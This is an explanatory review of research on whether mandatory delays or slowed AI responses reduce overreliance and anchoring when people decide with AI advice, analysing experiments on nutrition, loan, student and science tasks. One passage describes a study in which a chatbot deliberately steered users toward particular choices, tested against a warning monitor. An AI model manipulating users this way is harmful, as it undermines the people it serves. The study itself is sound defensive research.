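# Mandatory delays and slowed AI responses as a way to reduce bias in human decisions

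## What does it mean to slow down AI advice, and why might it help?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Banks use such models to manage credit risk, judges consult risk scores before they set bail or a sentence, and doctors read scans alongside a model's prediction. The person is there partly to catch the model's mistakes, but people are rather bad at this. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) describes how they accept wrong recommendations and override right ones, and how explanations of the model's reasoning have rarely helped as much as designers expected. Some researchers have therefore tried changing the timing of the advice. They hold the recommendation back for a few seconds, or they show it and stop the person from answering straight away, hoping the person will spend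 the time thinking about the case.

Slowing down AI advice runs against most software engineering, which aims for the fastest possible response. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, doubted that this aim suits every use. They suggested that a word processor should respond quickly, but that a slower answer may be worthwhile when deciding whether to consider someone for parole. They drew on "slow technology", a design tradition that Hallnäs and Redström began in 2001 to make room for reflection when people use computers. However, Hallnäs (2015), in *On the Philosophy of Slow Technology*, repeats the pair's warning that "slow" was a metaphor and did not refer to waiting times.

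### Where the wait can go

A loan officer might review an application with an AI that recommends approving or denying it. In the usual design, the application and the recommendation appear together, so she can accept the recommendation immediately.

With a delay before advice, the loan officer sees the application at once but the AI's recommendation only after a set time. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used a version of this in a nutrition task. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal for 30 seconds, under the message "AI is processing the image", before any suggestion appeared. Buçinca and colleagues hoped people would use the wait to form their own view, then check the AI's answer against it. The loan officer can do the same, but nothing requires her to, and she may spend the wait thinking about something else.

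That freedom distinguishes a delay from the more common procedure, in which people must record their own answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people judge AI advice, and 20 of them used a two-step or multi-step procedure of this kind. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real workplaces have no such step, and that people may cling to their first guess once they have committed to it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) also raises the concern that experts who have already put effort into deciding may pay less attention to the recommendation, even when it is right. A silent wait may avoid some of these problems because it doesn't require people to commit to an answer, but it also doesn't show whether they used the time to think.

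With a pause after advice, the loan officer sees the recommendation immediately but cannot submit a decision for, say, 15 seconds. She can use the time to look for something in the file that the model missed or to collect reasons for agreeing, but she cannot judge the application independently because she already knows what the AI recommends. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) describe a similar chatbot design by Joshi and Vogel, in which short prompts took longer to submit. This delayed the user's own action and encouraged people to write more. Chen and Gero also considered withholding the chatbot's reply for a long period, but dropped the idea because the lockout seemed out of proportion to a short conversational turn and might feel like a punishment. A longer wait may be more acceptable for a loan file that someone opens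 and decides only once.

Under a fixed decision time, the file and the recommendation stay on screen together for a set number of seconds, and the officer cannot go to the next case sooner. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds, which a pilot study suggested ranged from just enough time to ample time. The officer may click "deny" in the third second and wait out the rest, or change her mind in the twentieth. The clock sets a maximum as well as a minimum, so 10 seconds may rush a careful reader and 25 may hold up a quick one. If people do better with 25 seconds than with 10, the comparison alone can't show whether the longer time helped them or the shorter time hurt them.

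### What the wait might fix

One target is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first value or answer one sees. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1974 that people who start from a given figure adjust too little from it, because adjusting takes effort and they tend to stop as soon as they reach something plausible. In the loan case, the anchor is the AI's recommendation, and an officer who has read "deny" may explore the case for approval less. Rastogi and colleagues formally model anchoring as putting too much weight on the AI's prediction. They base their remedy on a later account, in which stopping early is a reasonable trade of accuracy for time. If that account is right, extra time with the advice in view should reduce anchoring. Delaying the advice instead gives people time to think before they see the anchor.

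Anchoring matters because it can lead to overreliance, which is following the AI's advice when it is wrong. The opposite error is underreliance, which is rejecting the advice when it is right. Both terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, so an officer who distrusts the system may still follow it on a busy afternoon. Some people also overrely on AI because they believe the machine knows better, and others because they lack the knowledge to contest it.

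The usual measure of overreliance also counts some decisions that the AI didn't change. If the officer would have denied the loan anyway and the AI wrongly recommends denial, her decision counts as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis report that newer measures deal with this by looking only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. These measures require a record of the first answer, which a plain delay before advice doesn't provide.

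Psychology's dual-process theory may help explain why people follow wrong advice that they could have caught. It divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). People default to quick judgment because analysis takes effort and mental shortcuts usually work; much of what we call expertise consists of these shortcuts. Applying this theory to AI advice, Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people seldom weigh each recommendation on its merits and instead act on a general impression of the AI's competence. If so, explanations can make matters worse, because people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

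A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision and prompts analysis. The idea comes from medicine, where *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) proposed that emergency doctors learn such strategies to prevent diagnostic errors. Typical examples are a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out", or a request to explicitly rule out one alternative. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice and counted a 30-second wait as another example.

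A delay alone is a weak method of this kind, though, because it doesn't tell the doctor what to think about, as a checklist does. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a recent medical review, recommends that doctors reconsider a diagnosis after certain events, such as a treatment failing, rather than relying on time alone.

Evidence from medicine is also discouraging. In *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020) reviewed several studies of telling doctors to slow down and found little benefit. In one study, residents spent longer on their cases but diagnosed them no more accurately. None of these studies involved AI, so they don't show whether a wait helps someone resist a wrong recommendation, but they give some reason to doubt that more time means better thinking.

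Slowing down may fail partly because haste isn't the cause of the error. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes a dispute among researchers over whether diagnostic errors come from biases in fast reasoning or from gaps in knowledge. An officer who doesn't know what three late payments predict about the fourth won't find out by looking at them for another 30 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues hypothesize that extra time helps only when the person already knows enough to give a different answer.

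### How to tell whether it worked

For a decision with two options, such as approve or deny, there is a simple way to connect reliance with results. Rejecting a wrong recommendation automatically gives the right answer, so a person can be right in two ways, and accuracy is the sum of them:

accuracy = P(agree when AI is right) × P(AI is right) + P(disagree when AI is wrong) × P(AI is wrong)

P stands for probability. Rastogi and colleagues write the relation this way, and Schoeffer and colleagues get the same sum by adding correct agreements to correct overrides.

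Now suppose the AI is right 75% of the time. Officers agree with 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25, or 77.5%, slightly better than the AI would manage alone. The bank then adds a delay. Officers become warier and agree with 85% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. Overreliance has dropped by a quarter, from 60% to 45%. Accuracy is now 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.25, which is 77.5% again. With 400 applications, the count comes out in whole numbers:

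| | No delay | With delay |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 300) | 270 | 255 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 100) | 40 | 55 |
| Correct decisions (of 400) | 310 | 310 |

The officers catch 15 more of the AI's mistakes and reject 15 more of its good answers. If each delay is 30 seconds, the delays also take up three hours and twenty minutes of the bank's staff time.

The two changes cancel because right recommendations are three times as common as wrong ones here. Each percentage point of lost agreement with right advice therefore offsets three points of reduced overreliance, and in this example the changes are 5 points and 15. In general, the break-even ratio is P(AI is right) divided by P(AI is wrong). For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the ratio is nine to one, and the same change in the officers' behaviour would lower their accuracy from 85% to 82%. With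 an AI that is right only 60% of the time, their accuracy would rise from 70% to 73%. The same delay, with the same effect on people, can therefore look like a success or a failure depending on how accurate the AI in the experiment was.

The overall rate of agreement can also mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Perfect accuracy is possible only if people follow the AI exactly as often as it is right, which here is 75% of the time, and they define anything above that as overreliance. The officers in the example followed 330 of 400 recommendations before the delay (82.5%) and 300 with it (75%). By that definition the delay eliminated overreliance, yet the officers still accepted 45 of the 100 wrong recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues' score for the quality of people's choices, which runs from 0 for the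 worst accuracy possible at a given rate of agreement to 1 for the best, fell from 0.57 to 0.55.

Schoeffer and colleagues found something similar with real people when they reanalysed an experiment that Tejeda and colleagues published in 2022. Participants classified everyday images and saw the AI's answer either from the start or only after giving their own. Answering first brought how often they agreed with the AI closer to the AI's accuracy, but made their final decisions less accurate.

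Accuracy counts approving a bad loan and refusing a good one as equal mistakes, though few banks would. It can also make a crude rule look good when one outcome is rare. If 95 of 100 applicants would repay, approving everyone is 95% accurate. Over a few cases, accuracy also depends heavily on luck. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that gives ten recommendations, seven of them right, to a person who follows seven but cannot tell right ones from wrong ones. They calculate that this person still has an 18.3% chance of being more accurate than the AI.

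The formula also needs adjusting when there are more than two options, because someone can reject the AI's wrong answer and then pick another wrong one. This was possible in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, as in the loan example, and the result was close to break-even. Across three forcing designs, including the 30-second wait, participants followed 48% of the wrong suggestions instead of 64%, while their overall accuracy was 57% instead of 56%.

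## Does a wait before the advice make people better at judging it?

The case for a delay before advice rests mostly on two experiments, from 2019 and 2021. They used different tasks and measured slightly different things, and only the 2019 experiment tested speed by itself.

### A slow algorithm in a visual task

Park and colleagues gave people simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm, and varied how quickly the advice came. They tested different people in each condition, both online and in person. Some algorithms gave good advice and others bad. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Park's (2020) master's thesis on the same work, reports that participants followed the good algorithms more and the bad ones "somewhat less" when the response was slow.

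The participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones less, so they probably did get better at telling them apart. A single shift in attitude can't easily produce both changes. People would have followed both kinds more if slow algorithms simply looked more impressive, and both kinds less if waiting simply annoyed them. But the effect was weaker for bad algorithms, where a designer worried about overreliance would most want it.

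Telling a good algorithm from a bad one is also a different skill from spotting a bad recommendation. Suppose a loan model is right 90% of the time, and an officer follows 80% of its recommendations with no idea which ones are wrong. She makes the right decision in 74% of cases. If a delay persuades her to follow 90% of them, and she still can't tell which are wrong, her accuracy rises to 82%. She now has a better idea of how good the model is, but she also overrelies on it more, because she accepts nine out of ten wrong recommendations instead of eight. An effect like the one Park and colleagues found could therefore raise accuracy with a generally reliable system without reducing overreliance, or even while slightly increasing it.

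Park also interviewed the in-person participants and concluded that the waiting was "not time wasted". Participants often used it to reflect on the task, comparing how they had reached an estimate with how the algorithm had reached its own, and reevaluating both. These accounts fit the behavioral result, but they come only from the in-person study, where participants were going to be asked about the experience afterwards. Online participants can spend the wait in another browser tab. A simple picture task is also very different from the parole decisions that Park and colleagues had in mind.

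### The 30-second wait in the nutrition task

Buçinca and colleagues included a wait in their 2021 experiment because of this earlier result. Their participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. Each choice had about ten options, so someone guessing at random would get the first right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

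The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control how it failed as well as how often. It got a quarter of the questions wrong by failing to recognize the main source of carbohydrates in the photo and suggesting a replacement for the ingredient with the next most, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. On a plate of rice, chicken and broccoli, for instance, it might overlook the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. Because the screen listed the ingredients that the AI had recognized, a participant could catch the mistake by checking the list against the picture. Few real systems make errors that are so easy to see. When a credit model misjudges an applicant, for example, the user has no list with an obvious omission to check.

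Five designs presented the AI's advice in different ways, and a sixth offered no AI at all. In two of them the suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation, which gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity of four possible replacements. One of these two also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three were cognitive forcing designs, with the same explanation:

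- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared only after the 30-second processing message.

Each participant did two blocks of 13 questions, with a different, randomly chosen design in each block. The first question in a block was practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the remaining 12. In the wait design, the delays in one block would add up to six and a half minutes, while the whole study took 15 minutes on average. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and another 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper leaves out, which left 199. Participants earned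 $2.50 each, and the best performer in each batch got $3 more.

The published results combine the three forcing designs into one group and the two immediate designs into another:

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the source when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong source | – | 64% | 48% |
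| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The second row shows how much harm a wrong suggestion did. People without any AI found the carbohydrate source about half the time on these questions, and people who saw the wrong suggestion immediately almost never did. The forcing designs recovered 19 of the 41 lost percentage points. About a quarter of answers were wrong in some way that the AI hadn't suggested, and that share was nearly identical in the two groups (26% and 27%). People who stopped following the wrong suggestion therefore mostly switched to the right ingredient, so the designs seem to have helped them find the answer and not merely distrust the AI.

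The evidence that forcing reduces overreliance is weaker for the complete decision, which includes the replacement. People followed the AI's wrong answer 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They got more of these decisions right with forcing, but their 9% accuracy was still only half that of people working alone.

Buçinca and colleagues had also predicted that forcing would improve overall performance, but the gains and losses nearly canceled out. On questions where the AI was right, people found the carbohydrate source about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing (calculated from the table). Both groups would have done better by always accepting the AI's choice of ingredient, which was right 75% of the time.

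### What people thought of the forcing designs

After each block, participants rated the design they had used from 1 to 5. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex than the immediate ones (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the forcing designs a little less (3.72 against 3.91) and were less willing to use them frequently (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They found the task about equally difficult with both kinds of design. People who had worked without AI found the task hardest and were least willing to use their version again.

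*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports Buçinca's view that participants disliked the interventions. The average ratings suggest a milder reaction, since the gap in willingness to use the designs was small, at 0.16 on a five-point scale, and people still preferred the forcing designs to having no AI.

The stronger evidence for a trade-off comes from correlations. When the AI was wrong, people performed better where they reported less trust in the system and less desire to use it, and where they found the task harder. Buçinca and colleagues read this as a conflict between what works and what people will accept. That may be right, but some of the causation could run the other way. A participant who has just caught three obvious mistakes by the AI has good reason to trust it less, whatever the interface was like. If so, lower trust is partly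 a sign that the design worked, and wouldn't necessarily make people abandon it.

### Did it help only people who like thinking?

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing designs might mainly benefit people who already enjoy effortful thought, a trait called need for cognition. They measured this trait with four questionnaire items and split the participants at the median. Overall, the higher group got both choices right 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the lower group.

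| When the AI was wrong | Higher group, immediate | Higher group, forcing | Lower group, immediate | Lower group, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong source | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Found the right source | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Got both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

All three changes were statistically significant among people with a higher need for cognition. Among people with a lower need for cognition, only the improvement in finding the right source was significant. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that the benefits went mostly to the higher group, and that forcing designs might widen an existing gap.

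The table supports a weaker version of this. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right source (21 and 17 points). Overreliance fell by 20 points in one group and 13 in the other, and the 13-point drop might well have been significant in a larger sample. Buçinca and colleagues tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. The best evidence for a real gap is the last row, where the higher group gained nine points and the lower group three, from a very low base.

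People who enjoy thinking followed the wrong advice more often than people who enjoy it less, 77% of the time against 50%. But when the second group rejected the advice, they often made a different mistake. With immediate explanations, they chose some other wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% for people who enjoy thinking. A person who answers carelessly will often disagree with the AI by accident, which lowers measured overreliance without improving decisions.

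People in the higher group trusted the forcing designs less than the immediate ones (3.56 against 3.89), wanted to use them less and found them more complex. The lower group's ratings of the two types didn't differ significantly on any measure, and their trust was 3.93 for both. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy effortful thought less might therefore accept stricter interventions and gain more from them, but the experiment didn't test this.

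In a later study of loan approval decisions with AI explanations, Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between people with high and low need for cognition. The experiment didn't test delays, so it can't refute the claim that forcing helps one group more. But it suggests that the large performance gap in the nutrition task may not appear elsewhere.

### How much of this is due to the wait?

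In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, overreliance fell from 64% to 48%, but that drop is an average across three designs: a 30-second wait, clicking for advice, and answering before seeing it. Buçinca and colleagues report no separate figures for the wait. It could easily be the weakest of the three, because it is the only one that doesn't require the person to do anything.

They report that the forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, but with samples this small, that is weak evidence that the designs work equally well. The pooled analysis covers 663 decisions on wrong suggestions, and each person made three of these per design, so each of the five AI designs had about 44 people. The standard error of the pooled 48% is about three percentage points, so for one design it would be roughly five. If people in the wait design followed 56% of the wrong suggestions and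 people in the other two followed 44%, the average would still be 48%, and a comparison between designs would miss the 12-point gap more often than not. The wait would then account for a drop of only eight points. The published numbers are equally consistent with the wait being the best of the three.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, which also tested the update design, people who weren't in a hurry overrelied on the advice about as much when they answered first as when they saw it from the start. If updating did little in the nutrition task too, the other two designs must have produced more of the effect there, which would be evidence for the wait. But the result could equally mean that forcing effects are fragile and the nutrition task happened to suit them.

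The experiment also had no condition in which people waited for advice without an explanation. Both immediate designs and the delayed one included explanations, so the results may not apply to bare recommendations, which give people much less to check. People who waited also saw a processing message, which may itself have changed what they thought of the AI, and the experiment had no silent wait for comparison.

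### Later tests

Forcing designs have had mixed results since 2021, which gives less reason to assume that the wait works. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of decisions about managing diabetes, reports that asking people for feedback, or having the AI ask them questions, encouraged deeper reflection but may have lowered their performance. It suggests that this was because the extra effort and scrutiny reduced trust.

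*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a monitor that warns people when a chatbot is trying to manipulate them. In a preregistered experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them toward particular choices. Without any help, they followed the steered recommendations 72% of the time. A warning they could dismiss reduced this to 54%. When the same warning required a written response, the figure was 63%, which was not significantly different from either of the other two. With 30 people in each group, the study could detect only fairly large effects. The experiment therefore doesn't show that requiring a response helped or that it did harm. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues, on decisions about mental health emergencies, as another case where cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI advice.

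None of these interventions was a wait, and having to write something may distract people in a way that a blank screen doesn't. More time also isn't a reliable sign of better judgment. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways of presenting a language model's advice on numerical estimates and law school admission test questions. People spent much longer on advice that left the answer implicit than on advice with a simple disclaimer, but they weren't necessarily better at judging when to rely on it.

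*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) reports the most direct later test of a delay before advice. Participants, all with at least an undergraduate degree, answered 30 two-option school science questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for people on their own.

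Whenever someone's trust had fallen below 5, the interface showed "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before revealing the AI's answer. The message was untrue, as the AI did no extra reasoning. Srinivasan and Thomason hoped the delay would lead distrustful people to take good advice more seriously. They measured success by adding the rates of overreliance and underreliance on questions where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The delay did little to reduce this total, even when trust was low, and final accuracy didn't improve.

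This result is disappointing for delays, but the experiment used them differently from the nutrition task. Buçinca and colleagues wanted people to form their own view before they saw the advice. In this experiment, people had already formed and recorded a view, so the delay had little to add. The delay was also meant to reduce underreliance rather than overreliance, and it was a third as long. With 30 people in each condition, and a delay that appeared only when trust was low, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

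The result is more relevant to Park and colleagues' finding that people followed good algorithms more when the algorithms responded slowly. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to produce the same change with an AI that was somewhat better than its users, but they didn't succeed. Perhaps a slow response helps people who are still making up their minds about an algorithm more than it helps those who have already seen it fail.

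An explanation worked better at these moments of low trust. In separate experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason gave distrustful users, some of them doctors making diagnoses, a few sentences supporting the AI's answer. Underreliance fell by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. People who doubt the AI may need a reason to believe it more than they need time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, though, because the interface also made people wait 15 seconds after the advice appeared so that they would read the explanation.

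In the same science task, a 10-second pause after the advice, with no new information, did reduce overreliance and improve accuracy among people whose trust was above 8. Srinivasan and Thomason used this pause only with high-trust people and the delay before advice only with low-trust people, so the experiment can't show whether the timing of the wait or the person's trust made the difference.

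## Does more time with the advice on screen reduce anchoring?

In Srinivasan and Thomason's science task, the AI's answer stayed on screen during the 10-second pause while people reconsidered it. If anchoring is the problem, a pause like this helps only if the answer influences people less as they spend more time thinking. The oldest theory of anchoring implies that it should, and Rastogi and colleagues tested this with AI advice.

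### Why people stop adjusting too soon

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman proposed that anchoring occurs because people adjust too little from the anchor. In one demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune land on a random number, then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. When they then estimated the actual percentage, their answers leaned toward the number on the wheel.

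In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2006) found that people adjusting from an anchor tend to stop at the first plausible answer they reach, unless they are both able and willing to look for a better one. For example, someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, realize that vodka freezes at a lower temperature, and keep going down until a number sounds about right. That number will be closer to 0°C than the other plausible ones. A forced wait makes people more able to keep adjusting, but it doesn't necessarily make them more willing.

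Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, argue that it can be sensible to stop adjusting early. In their account, people stop when more thought isn't worth the time it takes. They call this "resource-rational", meaning that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. If they are right, people should adjust more when they lose little by taking longer or when mistakes have serious consequences.

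In one experiment, people predicted when a commuter would get on a bus, given the timetable, some earlier departures and the time he reached the stop. They could think for as long as they liked. Each prediction earned up to 100 points, but in some rounds participants lost 30 points for every second they spent thinking. In the version closest to AI advice, 43 participants first had to say whether the commuter would leave before or after a particular time, which served as the anchor. Their predictions then moved 37% of the way from the anchor to the correct time when there was no time penalty, and 28% when there was one. Adjustments were largest when participants lost points for errors but not for time, but even then they covered only 44% of the distance.

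A fixed decision time also removes one reason to rush. A loan officer who can't leave the page for 25 seconds saves no time by deciding in five. But thinking still takes effort, and she may not make that effort if a bad loan has no consequences for her.

In the vodka example, people come up with the anchor themselves, whereas an AI recommendation comes from outside. Epley and Gilovich thought that people adjust only from their own anchors. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, argue that people adjust from both kinds, but that this is harder to detect when people don't know which way to adjust. The loan officer knows which way, since the only alternative to "deny" is "approve", but she can't move part of the way. For a decision like hers, the theory has to be about confidence. It would be that she starts out fairly sure that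 denial is right, becomes less sure as she thinks, and changes her answer only if she comes to think approval is more likely to be right.

### A model of anchoring on AI advice

Rastogi and colleagues put this into a formula. An unbiased person would combine what the case file suggests, what the AI's output suggests, and what she believed beforehand. Bayes' theorem says to express each as odds and multiply them. Rastogi and colleagues raise each one to a power, which represents how much weight the person gives it:

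final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The exponents all equal 1 for an unbiased person. β is above 1 when a person anchors on the AI, and γ is above 1 when they favor what they already believed (confirmation bias).

Suppose the AI recommends denying a loan to an officer whose prior odds are 1 to 1. The application favors approval by 3 to 1, and the AI's output favors denial by 2 to 1. With β at 1, the odds are 3 to 2 for approval, and she correctly overrides the AI. With β at 2, the AI's odds are squared to 4 to 1, so the total is 4 to 3 for denial, and she follows the AI. She starts following it when β passes about 1.6. If the application favored approval by 10 to 1, β would have to exceed 3.3. Reducing anchoring should therefore change decisions mainly where the evidence against the AI is moderate. If that evidence is overwhelming, she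 will reject the advice anyway, and if it is weak, even an unbiased person would accept it.

The formula doesn't include time, so Rastogi and colleagues add the hypothesis that β falls as people get more time to think. They can't observe β directly, so they measure how often people agree with the AI, which rises with β, all else being equal.

But the officer may also use the extra time to read the second page of the application. Suppose this raises the evidence for approval from 3:1 to 5:1. With β still at 2, the odds are 5:4 for approval, so she overrides the AI even though she is as anchored as before. The formula also treats the application and the AI's output as separate evidence, but the model probably used the same application. If so, she partly counts the same facts twice even when β is 1.

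### The student prediction experiment

Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. They showed ten facts about each student, including the parents' education, weekly study hours, absences and past failures. The AI was a simple statistical model they trained on real student records. Participants earned $4.50, including a $1 bonus meant to encourage accuracy.

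Participants first practiced on 15 students, and after each guess they saw the correct answer and the AI's prediction. Rastogi and colleagues told them the AI was 85% accurate. This was true of the practice cases, which the researchers had picked for that purpose, but the AI got only 66.5% of the test records right. The researchers deliberately overstated its accuracy because they needed people to anchor on its predictions.

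The main part had 36 students in four blocks of nine. This time the AI's prediction appeared together with the facts. Each block had a different fixed decision time (10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student), and the order of these times varied randomly between participants. Everyone saw the same students in the same order, so the same student appeared for 10 seconds to some people and 25 to others. This kept harder cases, practice or fatigue from consistently favoring one duration.

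Rastogi and colleagues made two cases in each block into probes by reversing the AI's prediction on screen. They chose students the AI had classified correctly with a stated probability of 60% to 80%, which gave a trained participant a reasonable chance of catching the error. They used only eight probes so that people wouldn't lose faith in the AI.

Participants rejected the wrong prediction in 48% of the probe cases with 10 seconds and in 67% with 25 seconds. A straight line fitted to the results for all four durations rises by one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points. Over 15 seconds, that is an improvement of 15 points, though it could plausibly be as small as 1.5 or as large as 27. Each participant saw only two probes at each duration, so each percentage comes from at most 94 decisions, and the 19-point gap between 10 and 25 seconds amounts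 to about 18 decisions.

In the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, whatever the duration. This suggests that longer waits didn't simply make people restless or contrary, and that the extra time probably didn't lead them to reject much more good advice. If accuracy on these cases stayed the same, going from 10 to 25 seconds raised overall accuracy by about four percentage points. That is one more correct decision for every 24 students, with six extra minutes on screen in total.

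It is less clear how much of the time people used. Rastogi and colleagues recorded when participants last clicked an answer, and found that these times fitted the four durations reasonably well. But someone can click early and keep thinking, or click late after thinking about something else. When asked at the end how often they had used all the time available, 15 participants said frequently, 24 occasionally, 6 rarely and 2 never, so about two thirds said they didn't regularly use the full time. The question covered all four durations together, so a person who needed all of the 10 seconds but never all of the 25 could reasonably have answered "occasionally".

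### Was it anchoring that changed?

Rastogi and colleagues conclude that more time reduces anchoring. In their experiment, people caught more of the planted errors with 25 seconds than with 10, but something other than reduced anchoring could explain this.

Ten seconds may have been too short for participants to read ten facts and the AI's prediction, choose an answer, and rate their confidence. The experiment had no comparison group that worked at its own pace. If participants would normally have taken 20 seconds, the result is mostly evidence against rushing them, and making them stay for 25 would help very little.

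Time pressure and imposed delay can both affect decisions, and a suitable experiment can separate their effects. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, report that a delay boosted deliberation and time pressure hindered it. The test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, which resembles wrong advice in some ways, although the temptation comes from the puzzle rather than an adviser.

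The experiment also needed a group that predicted the same cases without AI at each duration. If that group would have got 60% of the probe cases right in 10 seconds and 79% in 25, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 points at both durations, and the extra time did not reduce anchoring. If it would have got 75% right at either duration, the drop caused by the advice shrank from 27 points to 8, a large reduction in anchoring. The published results fit both possibilities. Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment did include people without AI, but only at 25 seconds. People who saw wrong advice for the same 25 seconds still did worse than that group.

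I think the most likely alternative explanation is that participants with more time read more of the file. A participant with 10 seconds may have noticed the student's good attendance and missed the three past failures. Whether officers became less anchored or better informed may not matter to a bank that just wants fewer bad decisions, but it does matter for choosing the length of the wait. If the benefit comes from reading, waiting should stop helping once the officer has finished the file, and an officer who already reads carefully would gain nothing.

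The false accuracy figure also makes anchoring harder to identify. An unbiased person who believes that an AI is 85% accurate should treat its prediction as evidence favoring that answer by nearly 6 to 1. But the predictions on screen were right in only 21 of the 36 cases, including the probes, which justifies a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. Someone who used 6 to 1 would look severely anchored, when her only mistake was to believe the instructions. Telling her the true accuracy might help more than giving her another 15 seconds.

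The planted errors were also easier to catch than most real ones. In a probe case, the facts on screen pointed to the right answer, at least by the model's weighting, and only the displayed prediction was wrong. When a model makes a mistake of its own, the facts usually point to the wrong answer, as with a student who has good attendance and no past failures but fails anyway. The AI made seven mistakes of its own in the 28 unaltered cases. Participants disagreed with it in about three of those cases on average, so even if every disagreement was with a real mistake, they still accepted about 60% of them. This held at every duration, so there is no sign that extra time helped much with the errors a real system would make.

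### Studies of numerical estimates

Few later studies have tested how time affects anchoring on AI advice. Srinivasan and Thomason's pause doesn't rush anyone, which avoids one problem with the student experiment. But their participants recorded their own answers before they saw the AI's, so it is uncertain how much, if at all, the AI's answers anchored them.

Psychologists have tested the theory more often with numerical estimates, and the results are discouraging. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four preregistered studies with 898 people in total, and none found that having more time reduced anchoring. The studies don't count equally against the theory, however:

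| Task | People | Time allowed | Did the anchor attract estimates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| River lengths | 180 | Two minutes in total, or unlimited | Yes |
| Distances between cities | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds each | No, it repelled them |
| Counting letters | 60 | One second each, or unlimited | No clear effect |
| General knowledge | 368 | Seven seconds each, or unlimited | Yes |

The city study comes closest to testing a fixed decision time. Participants saw a suggested distance and a countdown, and could mark their answer on a scale only in the last two seconds. They adjusted by nearly the same amount with 4 seconds as with 22. But on average they moved too far from the suggested number, overshooting the true distance by 29% of the gap between the two, so there was no pull toward the anchor for more time to reduce.

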